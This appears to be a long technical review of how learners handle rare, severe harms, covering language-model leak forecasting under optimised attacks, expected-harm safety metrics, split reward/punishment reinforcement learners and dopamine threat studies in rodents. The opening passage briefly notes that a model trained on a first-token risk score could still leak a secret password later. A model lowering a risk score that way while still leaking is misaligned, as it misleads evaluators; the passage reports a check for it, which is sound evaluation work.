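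In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, and so the error itself by a factor of about eight. Training the model directly to lower its risk cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6, although it reduced the highest chance of a leak by about as much.

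The advantage was less clear in a grid maze where 0.15% of layouts contained many traps. There, the method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training to earn more reward cut it by a factor of 15. The method did better only after Schwarzer and Niekum applied a fitted correction to both sets of forecasts, which raised the factors to 52 for the method and 26 for ordinary training. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

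This training needs a deployment-sized set of inputs that already includes the rare kind, so it offers no protection against a type of failure nobody thought to include. The experiments tested only new examples of kinds the model had trained on. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters. The risk score covered only the first word or word fragment of the reply, so a model could have lowered its score by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each version of one model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained version leaked it in none.

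### Expected harm as a metric

Some recent safety metrics combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, object to tests that treat every harmful answer from a language model as equally dangerous. They define the expected harm of an answer as its severity multiplied by the probability that the user can carry it out. A language model rates severity from 1 to 5 and also rates how much money, skill and equipment the user would need to act on the answer. The more the user would need, the lower the probability.

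They argue that benchmarks contain too many requests that hardly anyone could act on. Harmful requests in two collections of real conversations had average cost ratings of 1.35 and 1.13, and those in benchmarks were rated about 1.5 times as high. It makes sense to consider likelihood when deciding which common harms to work on first.

But multiplying severity by probability gives an average, so it has the same limits as an average reward. The harm from the risky action with L = 500 has an expected size of 0.5 per round, the same as a certain loss of 0.5. The five-point scales also shrink the largest harms, much as reward clipping does, because real harms can differ in size by factors of thousands and the severity scale allows only a factor of five. If, for example, the probability score were 6 minus the cost rating, a catastrophe that is very hard to bring about would score 5 × 1 = 5, the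 same as a minor harm that anyone could cause (1 × 5 = 5).

*R-BED* (2026) avoids the second problem by measuring severity in real units, such as money or hours of outage. It multiplies severity by the probability of a failure and the probability that the failure leads to harm, but notes that the result is not a validated forecast of losses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) instead multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. If a kind of request doesn't appear in the sampled conversations, its estimated risk is zero, even if the model would always comply with it.

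*SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms from language models, reports the mean, the spread and the tail separately. For the tail it uses conditional value at risk, here the average over the worst 5% of cases. In the running example, this average is about −9 for the risky action when L = 500 and −39 when L = 2,000, which reveals a danger that the mean of 0.499 hides. But if a tester calculates it from a thousand tries that happen to contain no harm, the average is 1 in both cases.

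## A separate signal for threat

An ordinary action value combines a harm with the rewards around it, so later rewards can hide the harm. Several designs use two predictors, one that learns from rewards and one that learns from harms, and combine their predictions only when the learner chooses an action. Intrinsic fear also predicts danger separately, but it combines the two signals during learning by subtracting the danger prediction from the Q-learner's target.

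Full separation is appealing because later gains can't erase the record of harm, but harmless rounds still may, depending on how the harm predictor learns.

### MaxPain

In *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, Elfwing and Seymour (2017) proposed MaxPain, a learner with two predictors, partly because some evidence suggests that the brain has a separate system for punishment. They argue that Q-learning's best-case predictions don't always lead to the safest behaviour. MaxPain also learns worst-case predictions of harm.

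The learner first splits each reward r into a gain, r⁺ = max(r, 0), and a harm, r⁻ = min(r, 0), so one of the two is always zero. It then updates two action values:

Q⁺(s, a) ← Q⁺(s, a) + α⁺[r⁺ + γ⁺ max Q⁺(s′, a′) − Q⁺(s, a)]

Q⁻(s, a) ← Q⁻(s, a) + α⁻[r⁻ + γ⁻ min Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q⁻(s, a)]

Here α is a learning rate, γ a discount factor and s′ the next situation. The first line assumes that the learner will take the most rewarding action next, and the second that it will take the most harmful one. To choose an action, the learner compares the scores

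wQ⁺(s, a) + (1 − w)Q⁻(s, a)

where w, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on gains. Later versions of MaxPain allow the separate learning rates and discount factors shown here, and some of them mix two policies instead of two values.

Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid world and in a delayed version of mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They report that it learned faster early on and explored more safely.

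### One predictor in two parts

In the running example there is no next situation, so the max and min drop out and only the split remains. A learner with accurate averages has Q⁺ = 0.999 for the risky action, and Q⁻ = −0.5 or −2 depending on L. For the safe action, the values are 0.2 and 0. The risky action scores higher when

L < 799 × w/(1 − w)

With w = 0.5 the limit is 799, the same as for a single average. With w = 0.3 it is 342, so the learner takes the safe action even when L = 500. But a designer could get the same choice from a single average by multiplying every penalty by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

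The split doesn't stop the memory of a harm from fading either. Suppose L = 2,000 and both predictors have a learning rate of 0.1. A first harm lowers Q⁻ by 200 and Q⁺ by 0.1, and each clean repeat then removes a tenth of both shortfalls. With equal weights, the risky action ranks first again after 53 clean repeats, the same number as with one predictor. Q⁻ returns toward zero because each clean repeat updates it with a harm of zero, even though the ordinary reward of 1 never enters it.

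This holds for any fixed w. If C is the combined score and both predictors share a learning rate α, adding the two updates gives

C ← C + α[wr⁺ + (1 − w)r⁻ − C]

That is the ordinary update for one predictor, with harms rescaled relative to gains. The same is true in multi-step problems if both predictors use the same data and discount factor and evaluate the same policy. It is also true if each predictor is a weighted sum of the same features. A separate harm predictor can therefore change the outcome only if it differs in some other way, such as how long past data affect it, how it accounts for future outcomes, what data it receives or how its weight varies.

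Memory is the simplest of these to change. The table shows how many harm-free repeats it takes after a first harm for the risky action to rank first again. The weights are equal, and the learning rate for gains is 0.1.

| How the harm predictor learns | L = 500 | L = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of 0.1 | 40 | 53 |
| Learning rate of 0.01 | 183 | 321 |
| Learning rate of 0.001 | 0 (it stays first) | 916 |
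| Stores the whole loss at once, then loses 0.1% of it per clean repeat | 6,435 | 7,821 |

A single predictor with a learning rate of 0.001 would reflect the harm in its estimate for about as long, but it would learn everything else slowly. Starting from zero, it would need 2,302 tries to reach an estimate of 0.9 for an ordinary reward of 1, whereas a separate gain predictor with a rate of 0.1 needs 22.

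The last row comes closest to a permanent record. With L = 2,000, the chance of 7,821 clean repeats in a row is about one in 2,500, so the learner has effectively given up the risky action for good. With L = 500, the risky action is better on average, but the learner gives it up almost as firmly, so a long memory for harm makes the hot stove effect worse.

Lin, Cecchi and colleagues (2019), in *A Story of Two Streams*, give each predictor its own fading factor, which multiplies the old estimate at every update. Their settings imitate psychiatric and neurological conditions, and the chronic pain setting, for example, makes past gains fade faster than past losses. Even with a fading factor of 1, which adds no fading, the usual update still shrinks the old estimate of harm by the learning rate. Their split learners outperformed ordinary Q-learning on simulated tasks, on data from a gambling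 experiment and in a version of Pac-Man with changing rewards, while MaxPain did poorly in Pac-Man. Lin and colleagues say it may take more tests to establish when splitting helps.

### Worst actions and worst luck

The min in the harm predictor also matters in problems with several steps. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (Wang and Uchibe, 2024) shows this in a small maze where the only signal is −0.1 for hitting a wall. A predictor that uses max gives every position a value of 0, which is correct for a learner that never hits anything but doesn't show where the walls are. With min and a discount factor of 0.9, a position beside a wall has a value of −1, the discounted total for hitting that wall forever. The value is −0.9 one step away and −0.81 two steps away, so the learner can use these values to tell how far it is from a wall.

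The map can also make MaxPain too cautious. Suppose a learner with L = 2,000 can either stay outside a room for a reward of 0 or go in and choose once between the safe and risky actions. A Q-learner values the room at 0.2, because it would take the safe action there. MaxPain values the room at 0.999 for gains and −2 for harms, so with equal weights it stays outside. Going in would be better on average even for a learner that took the risky action by accident 5% of the time, since it would average 0.14 in the room.

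In MaxPain, "worst case" refers only to the learner's choice of action. The harm prediction is computed as if the learner will choose the most harmful action, but it averages over what happens after each choice, so a loss of 2,000 with a probability of 0.001 counts as −2. Until the learner first experiences that loss, it counts as 0. MaxPain therefore doesn't make a rare harm easier to find, and it gives the harm more than its average weight only if the designer sets w below 0.5.

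Wang and Uchibe also tested softened versions of MaxPain on a simulated wheeled robot in three mazes, with a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for hitting a wall. Their method did better than the standard learners. But in two of the mazes, its gain predictor used a discount factor of 0.99 where the standard learners used 0.9, and its harm predictor learned 25 times more slowly than its gain predictor. They did five runs per method and found that the ranking of the methods was sensitive to such settings, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from predicting gain and harm separately.

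### A fear signal with a variable weight

*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2024) keeps the update rules simple and varies the weight on fear instead. Its method, Pavlovian avoidance learning, combines what psychologists call instrumental and Pavlovian learning. An agent uses instrumental learning to learn which actions bring reward, and Pavlovian learning to learn which situations predict harm. Pavlovian learning also triggers built-in responses such as pulling back.

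The instrumental part is an ordinary Q-learner that receives every reward and every harm. The Pavlovian part receives only pain, p = −min(r, 0), which is a positive number, and it stores one fear value for each situation:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[p + γV(s′) − V(s)]

An action's score is (1 − ω)Q(s, a), plus ωV(s) if the action is a withdrawal. The weight ω ranges from 0 (no fear) to 1. Fear therefore raises the score of every withdrawal but doesn't lower the score of the action that caused the harm. The learner then uses these scores to choose an action by Boltzmann exploration.

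In the flexible version, ω depends on how surprising recent outcomes have been. The learner keeps a running average Ω of the size of its prediction errors, ignoring their sign, and sets

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

where κ is a scaling constant. Fear has more influence while the learner still makes large errors and less once outcomes become predictable.

Mahajan and colleagues tested this in a grid world with a goal worth 1 and painful squares worth −0.1 each. One move in ten slipped sideways. They ran each learner for 1,000 attempts at reaching the goal, repeated this ten times, and measured safety by total pain and efficiency by total steps.

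| Weight on fear | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | Less pain than with no fear, but more than at 0.5 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | Least pain of the three fixed weights, but more steps |
| Fixed at 0.9 | Poor on both pain and steps |
| Flexible, settling at 0.42 | Nearly as little pain as 0.5, with far fewer steps |

The flexible weight stayed well above zero because the slips never became predictable. Mahajan and colleagues tuned κ and the speed of the running average separately for each grid world, and they claim only that good settings exist. The main comparison also didn't test a fixed weight of 0.42, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from changing the weight during learning and how much from ending at a good value.

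Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) have since used a Pavlovian signal in a design for drones and other vehicles that search for a target. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, features of the radio environment act as warning cues that push the vehicle towards or away from an area. The system also plans ahead with a model of its surroundings. In simulation, it learned faster and moved more safely than standard learners.

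### When fear hides the reward

A Q-learner learns a route backwards, starting with the step that reaches the goal. If fear keeps the learner away from the steps along the route, their Q values stay too low to counteract the fear. At ω = 0.9 the score also keeps only a tenth of each Q value, so the learner's choices become more random where fear is weak. An attempt ends only at the goal, so a learner that wanders longer has more chances to slip onto a painful square.

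Mahajan and colleagues examined this in two more mazes. In a T-maze, the larger of two rewards lay behind a painful patch. After discounting, the larger reward was worth slightly more than the smaller one, and a learner with no fear chose each about half the time. As the fixed weight on fear rose, the value of the larger reward spread less far back along the route, and the learner chose the smaller one more often. The other maze had three routes to the goal, and only the longest was free of pain. Raising the weight to about 0.7 made the learner safer, but raising it further could cause both more pain and more steps.

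The running example shows how fast the effect of ω grows. Here the safe action serves as the withdrawal. While the learner keeps taking the risky action, its average fear is 0.001 × L. Adding ω times this fear to the safe action has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying L by 1/(1 − ω).

| ω | L multiplied by | L = 500 counts as | Higher-scoring action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 556 | risky |
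| 0.42 | 1.7 | 862 | safe |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,000 | safe |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5,000 | safe |

A reviewer for eLife similarly objected that a plain Q-learner with larger punishments would probably give the same results in the grid world. Mahajan and colleagues replied that this was possible and that they did not claim the fear system was necessary. They see it as a plausible way for a brain to give punishment more weight. The fear learner does have one real advantage over the plain one, because it has prior knowledge of which moves are withdrawals. This knowledge came from earlier training in the same maze with only punishments, and another reviewer pointed out that such training would itself be very dangerous. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the knowledge to evolution.

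They also describe the fear memory as "un-erasable", which is true only in the sense that rewards don't enter it. Harmless visits are recorded as zeros, which lower it. In the running example with L = 500 and a learning rate of 0.1, a harm raises fear by 50, and 44 harmless rounds bring that below 0.5. Rounds in which the learner took the safe action count too, since the fear is attached to the situation. The ordinary value of the risky action still reflects the harm, because that value doesn't change while the learner avoids the action.

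The flexible weight has a further weakness with rare harms. During a long run without a harm, the risky action gives a reward of 1 every time, so the prediction errors shrink to almost nothing and ω falls to zero. If the running average gives each new error a weight of 1% and κ is 1, a harm of 2,000 raises Ω by about 20, and ω is back below 0.1 after about 530 rounds of the safe action. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 tries therefore tends to come when the weight on fear is low. The scheme suits the painful squares in the grid world better, because the learner encounters them often.

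### An experiment with jellyfish

Mahajan and colleagues also looked for a flexible weight in people. In virtual reality, 28 healthy volunteers responded to jellyfish of four colours over 240 trials. On each trial, the volunteer touched the jellyfish or withdrew their hand, then received a painful electric shock or nothing. Touching was the correct response to one colour, and withdrawing was correct for another. The correct response led to a shock 20% of the time, and the wrong one 80% of the time. For the first half of the experiment, the other two colours led to a shock half the time whatever the volunteer did. In the second half, they followed the same rules as the first two.

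The volunteers received 89 shocks on average, compared with the 120 expected from guessing. Direct measures of their choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant bias towards withdrawal. Mahajan and colleagues then fitted four learning models to the data. The one with a flexible weight on fear best predicted choices, both alone and together with reaction times. Most of the improvement over the simplest model came from adding a constant bias, which for most people was a tendency to touch. The next largest improvement came from replacing a fixed weight on fear with a flexible one.

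In the fitted model, the weight fell as the experiment went on. But the outcomes only became more predictable, so the experiment can't separate the effect of predictability from anything else that changes with time, such as people getting used to the shocks. Mahajan and colleagues say that a stricter test would also include colours that become less predictable. The shocks were also common, at 37% of trials, and the task offered no rewards. The experiment gives evidence about how people handle frequent pain, but not about how they would weigh a rare disaster against a steady gain.

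### Remembering pain in a body that wears out

Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, studies a harder case, in which a learner has one body and can only find out how fast it wears by using it. Nociception is the sensing of damage, which people usually feel as pain. Maass's agents don't update their policies during their working lives. They can only sense the strain of each activity while they perform it, and remember it.

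The main example is a simulated floor layer whose knee cartilage wears away. The best-paid work involves the most kneeling. Once a year, the worker picks the best-paying mix of work whose remembered strain is below a ceiling. Work it hasn't tried counts as painless. A forgetting rate sets how quickly the record fades for work it has stopped doing. At a rate of 1, the record vanishes after one period, and at 0 it lasts for life. The table gives averages over 2,000 simulated knees that wear at different rates.

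| What the worker does | Age when floor laying ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Works at full effort and feels nothing | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Feels strain but remembers only the latest period | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Feels strain and remembers it | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Spares the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

Memory accounts for 3.4 to 3.9 of the 4.4 years that feeling and remembering add. Workers notice strain only during the work that causes it. Without a lasting memory, a worker who switches to gentler tasks soon forgets that the heavy ones caused strain, so they again look like the best-paid painless option. This worker resumed heavy work 6.6 times per career on average, while the worker with a lasting memory never did. Neural networks can go through a similar cycle, forgetting a danger they have learned to avoid.

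With the memory, 69% of the knees lasted longer than they did for a worker who knew nothing about knees. None wore out sooner, but 23% of the workers produced less over their careers. As the last row shows, a worker who spared the knee from the start kept working almost two years longer than one who learned from pain, but produced somewhat less. Maass also trained agents across a large population of bodies, so they started work with a good general schedule. For them, the pain signal added only 0.65 years and reduced output by 0.54. A company with records from thousands of similar robots is closer to this second case.

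Maass gives three conditions for the signal to help. The threat has to be unpredictable for the individual, easy to avoid and very harmful if ignored. To test them, Maass filed a prediction and then built a simulated fleet in which each machine could do eight kinds of work of nearly equal value. One kind was dangerous, but which one differed from machine to machine, and a machine's third incident destroyed it. The machines had a more elaborate memory, which one strong signal could write. The memory could fade through extinction, the weakening of a learned fear when no harm follows, and later recover. With both signal and memory, 15% of the machines were lost, compared with 55% without the signal and 53% without the memory. These results come from training with no added randomness. At the default setting, the fleet with both had a median loss of 38%, which was worse than Maass had predicted.

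The running example fails at least one of the conditions. Avoiding the risky action gives up 0.8 in every clean round, a large share of the usual gain of 1. The danger is also the same for every learner, so a designer with data from many of them could specify the better action for each new one, which wasn't possible in the fleet.

Memory can even do harm. Maass simulated a care robot that lifts patients until its safety certification lapses. Reading its own strain raised its service life from 51.5 months to 323.3, but adding memory cut it by 34.2 months. The robot could already calculate the strain of every activity from its motor signals, including activities it wasn't performing, so memory added no new information. A simulated rover gained little from the strain signal because its wear followed directly from its load. Caution alone added 181 months to its life, and sensing strain added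 another 15.

### What a separate record allows

In a weighted sum, a large enough reward can always outweigh the harm. With L = 2,000 and w = 0.3, MaxPain avoids the risky action at its usual gain of 1 but takes it once the gain exceeds about 4.9. The reviewer who proposed larger punishments also warned that a learner with a fixed weight on fear would accept death for a large enough reward. Maass's floor layer has a limit on strain, and higher pay can't compensate for exceeding it. Setting such a limit is a choice of objective, but the learner needs a separate estimate of harm to apply it.

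A separate estimate also lets the designer change the weight given to a harm after training. Suppose a learner has settled on estimates of 0.999 for gains and −0.5 for harms with L = 500, and the designer then finds that the true loss is 2,000. Multiplying the harm estimate by four gives −2, and the learner switches to the safe action without suffering another harm. If the learner had stored only the total, 0.499, the harm portion could not be recovered from it, and the learner would have to collect new experience. To reweight one kind of harm among several, the designer needs a separate predictor for that kind.

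The harm predictor also needs examples of harm, and a learner that avoids harm collects few. For this reason, Wang and Uchibe's 2024 method sorts experience into two replay buffers. For each action the learner takes, it compares how likely a pain-seeking policy and a reward-seeking policy were to choose that action. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the experience has a 90% chance of going into the harm predictor's buffer. In the robot mazes, two buffers worked better than one. However, the sorting depends on the action, not on whether harm followed, so a rare harm can still go into the wrong buffer.

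In their latest version, the two systems interact during learning as well as when the agent chooses an action. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier designs kept reward and punishment too independent. Each system now has a penalty for straying from a policy that the other has learned, so the harm predictor influences which rewards the learner expects to reach. In grid worlds and simulated robot navigation, this made learning safer and more stable than their previous method did, with competitive task performance. Early estimates are poor, and a confident mistake in one system could mislead the other, so the designer can keep the coupling weak at first by blending each policy with random choice.

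Wang and Uchibe also point out that learners of this kind use failures as training signals, whereas methods built around safety constraints are designed to prevent them. A harm predictor that starts at zero stays at zero until the first failure, however long its memory.

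## Threat learning in animal brains

Some designers of separate harm predictors took the idea from the brain. An animal could treat harm as a negative reward and include it in one running average, as a plain Q-learner does, or it could learn about harm and reward separately and combine them when it acts. Experiments on rats and mice support some separation, but few involve rare or severe harms.

### Rats and a four-minute delay

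Most experiments on risk in animals use outcomes with probabilities above 10%. *Specific Sensitivity to Rare and Extreme Events*, a study in the journal eLife, used probabilities below 1%. Twenty rats chose between four holes by poking their noses into them. About half the pokes brought sugar pellets, and the rest brought a delay during which the rat couldn't earn any. Each hole combined one of the two delay schedules below with one of the two pellet schedules.

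| Schedule | 50% of outcomes | 40% | 10% | Rare extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped delays | 6 seconds | 12 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Uncapped delays | 3 seconds | 9 seconds | 36 seconds | 240 seconds |
| Steady pellets | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Jackpot pellets | 1 | 3 | 12 | 80 |

Without the 240-second delay, the uncapped schedule is slightly better, with an average delay of 8.7 seconds compared with 9.3. It becomes worse once the 240-second delay makes up more than about 0.3% of delays. Similarly, the jackpot schedule gives fewer pellets on average than the steady one unless the 80-pellet reward comes often enough.

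Before the test began, the rats had long training and experienced each extreme outcome at least four times. The study is therefore about how rats use what they already know about a rare loss, rather than how they discover it. The test lasted 41 sessions of 20 minutes, or about 6,000 choices per rat.

Thirteen rats mostly used the two holes with capped delays. About half of them avoided exposure to the 240-second delay in more than 90% of their choices, but sought the jackpot only part of the time. Five others split their choices mainly between a hole with capped delays and jackpots and a hole with neither, so they remained exposed to the long delay. The last two rats fitted neither pattern. After an extreme delay, the rats shifted slightly further towards capped delays over their next ten choices, while a jackpot had no clear effect.

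A learner with an accurate average would also have chosen capped delays, because always choosing them would have meant less waiting over the whole test. So avoiding the long delay doesn't by itself show that rats store it separately. But a running average can quickly stop reflecting a long delay. With a learning rate of 0.1, a 240-second delay makes an uncapped hole look worse than a capped one for only about 35 further delays at that hole.

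The researchers therefore fitted learning models to each rat's choices. Their fullest model gives each hole the value

λ₁ × (average gain) + λ₂ × (average loss) + γ₁ (if the hole can give a jackpot) + γ₂ (if it can give the 240-second delay)

The first two terms are running averages, and even the simplest version of the model could learn from gains and losses at different speeds. The last two are fixed amounts that apply once the rat has experienced the extreme outcome at that hole, and both are zero in plain Q-learning. For 17 of the 20 rats, a model with at least one of these extra terms fitted best, even after a penalty for the added complexity. For most rats, the best model excluded extreme outcomes from the running averages. Among the 13 avoiders, γ₂ was clearly negative.

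A fixed penalty is permanent, unlike a running average, because harmless rounds don't reduce it. But it doesn't depend on how likely the harm is. In the running example, the risky action's ordinary rewards average 1, so any fixed penalty above 0.8 makes the learner choose the safe action. The learner would make the same choice with L = 500, where the risky action is better on average, and even if the harm came once in a million tries.

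### What else could explain the rats' choices

eLife publishes its reviews, and the two reviewers disagreed. One wrote that the study convincingly shows that extreme events receive special treatment. The other argued that the design can't isolate them, because the holes that could give a 240-second delay also gave 36-second delays fairly often and had more variable delays in general. Even without the extreme delay, the standard deviation is 9.5 seconds on the uncapped schedule and 3.4 on the capped one. A rat that disliked variable or moderately long waits would have avoided the same two holes.

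The researchers replied that the 36-second delays aren't long enough to make the uncapped schedule worse on average, and that variance alone poorly describes outcomes with such extreme values. The first point answers the objection only if rats care about nothing but the average. The researchers also found similar patterns in people, using a version of the experiment without the intermediate outcomes. This addresses the objection more directly, but they describe the results as preliminary.

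The same reviewer pointed out that γ₂ raises or lowers the appeal of two holes, whatever the reason. This is a problem because the researchers hadn't assigned the schedules at random. They gave capped delays and jackpots to each rat's favourite hole from training, and the other schedule with capped delays to its second favourite. Rats that kept to their favourite holes would therefore look like rats that avoid extreme losses. The researchers answered that the rats changed their choices considerably after training, by a median of 29%. That rules out a completely fixed habit, but the rats could still have had a weaker preference for certain holes.

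The hot stove effect could also produce this avoidance in a rat that keeps only a single running average, and four rats experienced the 240-second delay only once during the test. The researchers took the rats' steady participation over 41 sessions as evidence against a strong hot stove effect, but the effect would lead a rat to avoid one option, not to give up the whole task. The study shows that many rats steadily avoid options with a rare extreme loss, but it gives weaker evidence that they do so by storing that loss separately from their averages.

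### A dopamine signal for threat

Studies that record or change brain activity can test for separate learning more directly. Most of this work concerns dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to influence others, and the striatum, a deep brain region that helps control actions. In the standard account, dopamine signals a reward prediction error, rising when an outcome is better than expected and falling when it is worse, so a harm counts as a negative reward.

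*Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli* (Menegas, Akiti and colleagues, 2018) reports a different pattern in the tail, or back end, of the striatum. Dopamine activity there rose with the novelty and intensity of a stimulus and didn't follow the value of rewards. When the researchers destroyed the neurons that supply this dopamine, mice still reacted normally to new or intense stimuli at first but avoided them less afterwards. When the researchers stimulated the dopamine fibres, mice avoided the choice that triggered the stimulation and partly regained their earlier avoidance of a familiar object. The researchers concluded that dopamine supports at least two kinds of learning, one about value and one about external threats.

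Both regions respond to some bad outcomes, so they don't divide outcomes neatly into good and bad. In *Double threat in striatal dopamine signaling*, a commentary on the experiments, Siciliano, Mills and Tye (2018) note that tail dopamine rose after a puff of air or a loud tone but barely changed after a bitter taste or a missing reward. They suggest that tail dopamine responds to signs of possible bodily harm. In the ventral striatum, a region linked to reward, dopamine activity fell after air puffs, bitter tastes and missing rewards. This overlap is closer to the design by Mahajan and colleagues, in which the ordinary learner also receives every harm, than to MaxPain's strict split.

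A threat prediction error should shrink as a harm becomes expected. Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine prediction error signaling in a unique nigrostriatal circuit*, tested this by playing a tone to mice and then giving them a foot shock. Over five pairings, the dopamine response to the shock fell and the response to the tone grew. In trained mice, the shock produced a larger response when it came without the tone than when it followed the tone.

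Blocking the signal during the shock weakened learning, and boosting it during a mild shock strengthened learning. Mice that lost these neurons before training developed less fear of the tone but still learned normally to link a tone with a reward. Mice that lost them after training still feared the tone three weeks later. The neurons therefore help form the memory, but the brain can keep and use it without them.

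When Zafiri and colleagues left out the shock on half of the trials, tail dopamine showed no significant response. An ordinary prediction error would have changed sign and lowered the expected harm. A learner with only the tail dopamine signal could raise its fear but not reduce it. Other dopamine neurons do respond when an expected harm fails to arrive, so the brain may use different signals to learn and unlearn fear.

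Unlike the harm predictors in MaxPain, animals also don't have to start with a fear of zero. *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (2022) uses a model to explain how mice approach new objects. In the model, novelty itself sets an initial expectation of threat, which threat prediction errors then adjust. This gives a learner some caution before the first harm, but the caution may not last long enough. If a learner starts with a fear of 1 for the risky action and uses a learning rate of 0.1, its fear falls to 0.01 after 44 harmless tries. The chance of the harm occurring within 44 tries is only 4%.

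### Mice and a harmless monster

Unlike foot shocks, many threats that animals avoid have never hurt them. In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025) let thirsty mice leave a shelter to fetch water from an arena. At the far end was a "monster", an object that moved back and forth with a loud noise whenever a mouse crossed an invisible line, but never touched the mice.

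All the mice crossed the line on their first attempt, and most fled without drinking. Later that day they increasingly turned back before the monster moved. Over the following sessions they got the water more often, though they still returned to the shelter faster than they did without the monster. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues infer that the mice still recognised the threat but had learned to override it. In a learning program, this would be like lowering the weight on a harm prediction while keeping the prediction.

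Tail dopamine surged when the monster charged, and it surged more for a big monster than a small one. The researchers then altered different parts of the system.

| Change to the tail of the striatum | Effect on the mice |
|---|---|
| Destroyed its dopamine supply | Avoided the monster less and got more water |
| Raised dopamine with a drug | Avoided even a small monster more often |
| Destroyed neurons with D1 dopamine receptors | Avoided the monster less |
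| Destroyed neurons with D2 dopamine receptors | Behaved normally on the first day but didn't improve later |

Most of these groups had only six mice, but the results were consistent with each other. Losing the dopamine supply or the D1 neurons didn't change how well mice collected water when there was no monster, so they hadn't simply become keener on water. The opposite effects of D1 and D2 neurons also suggest that the brain has one mechanism for avoiding a threat and another for overcoming it. Avoidance was a mistake in this task, though, because the monster was harmless. The mice without tail dopamine did better because they reached the water more often despite the monster. They still hurried back to the shelter as fast as normal mice did, so they had noticed the monster.

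In a later study, *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum*, Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found a less clear separation between reward and threat. They used a similar task but destroyed the dopamine supply to the ventral striatum instead. The mice became worse at pursuing distant rewards, as the standard account predicts, but they also avoided the monster less, much like mice without tail dopamine. Recordings still showed different signals in the two regions. Ventral dopamine followed how fast a mouse was moving towards its current goal, whether water or the shelter, while tail dopamine followed how close the monster was and which way the mouse was facing relative to it.

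A fleeing animal must notice the danger and head for safety, and reaching safety can be a goal like any other. Both systems can therefore contribute to avoidance even if they learn different things. The result also means that a loss of avoidance after damage to one region doesn't prove that threat learning happens only there.

### Errors about actions

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a different role for dopamine in the same part of the brain. The researchers recorded dopamine there as mice learned to go left or right for a reward, depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. Dopamine rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, whatever reward followed. The response shrank as the mouse became more consistent and grew again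 when an unfamiliar sound replaced the usual one.

They interpret this as an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted it. If a mouse already goes left nine times out of ten after a high tone, going left again is barely surprising. A learner that reduces such errors comes to repeat its usual actions, so it can form habits from this signal but can't learn from it which actions are good.

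When the researchers stimulated tail dopamine as mice made their choice, the mice became more likely to repeat that choice after the same kind of sound. They didn't avoid places where they received the stimulation, even at a higher power than it took to change their choices. This conflicts with the avoidance that Menegas and colleagues reported and fits better with the results of Zafiri and colleagues. They also found no avoidance from stimulation alone, but stimulation strengthened learning about a real shock, so a signal can help an animal learn about a harm without being unpleasant itself.

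Greenstreet and colleagues also saw responses to threats in the same region of the same mice, and suggest that two genetically distinct groups of dopamine neurons may carry the threat and action signals. If so, experiments that destroy or stimulate all the dopamine fibres in the tail affect both signals at once. The threat account better explains the shock and monster experiments, while the action account explains why mice without tail dopamine were slower to learn the sound task, which involved no threat. Researchers would need to control each group of neurons separately to settle how much each account explains.

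A decline in tail dopamine also helps mice return to seeking rewards. Hokkaido University's *Beyond threat lies the reward* describes a 2026 study by Tsuruga and colleagues, in which one odour predicted water, another an air puff and a third nothing. Mice first learned to blink at the air-puff odour. As they got used to the puffs, they blinked less and began to anticipate the water earlier. Their tail dopamine response to the puff fell over the same period, and when the researchers prevented this fall, the mice adapted more slowly and sought the water less effectively. This agrees with the threat account and suggests that a threat signal that stays high can interfere with learning about rewards.

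### Frequent threats and rare harms

Getting used to a threat works well when the threat is as mild as it seems. The monster charged every time a mouse crossed the line and never hurt it, so repeated encounters were good evidence that the mouse was fairly safe. But suppose a predator killed once in 1,000 encounters. A mouse would have a 95% chance of surviving its first 50, and if each one made it less afraid, it would become bolder towards something deadly. The Hokkaido mice adapted to an air puff they met repeatedly, which doesn't show how fear changes between harms that are hundreds of encounters apart.

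The other brain experiments have the same limitation. Zafiri and colleagues gave a shock after every tone during ordinary training and after half of the tones in the omission test. Even in the virtual-reality experiment on people, shocks came on more than a third of trials. The fear that lasted three weeks in mice is evidence of a durable memory, but most update rules also don't lower an estimate just because time passes. A better test would follow a tone with a shock once in several hundred presentations and measure how much fear remains after the harmless ones in between.

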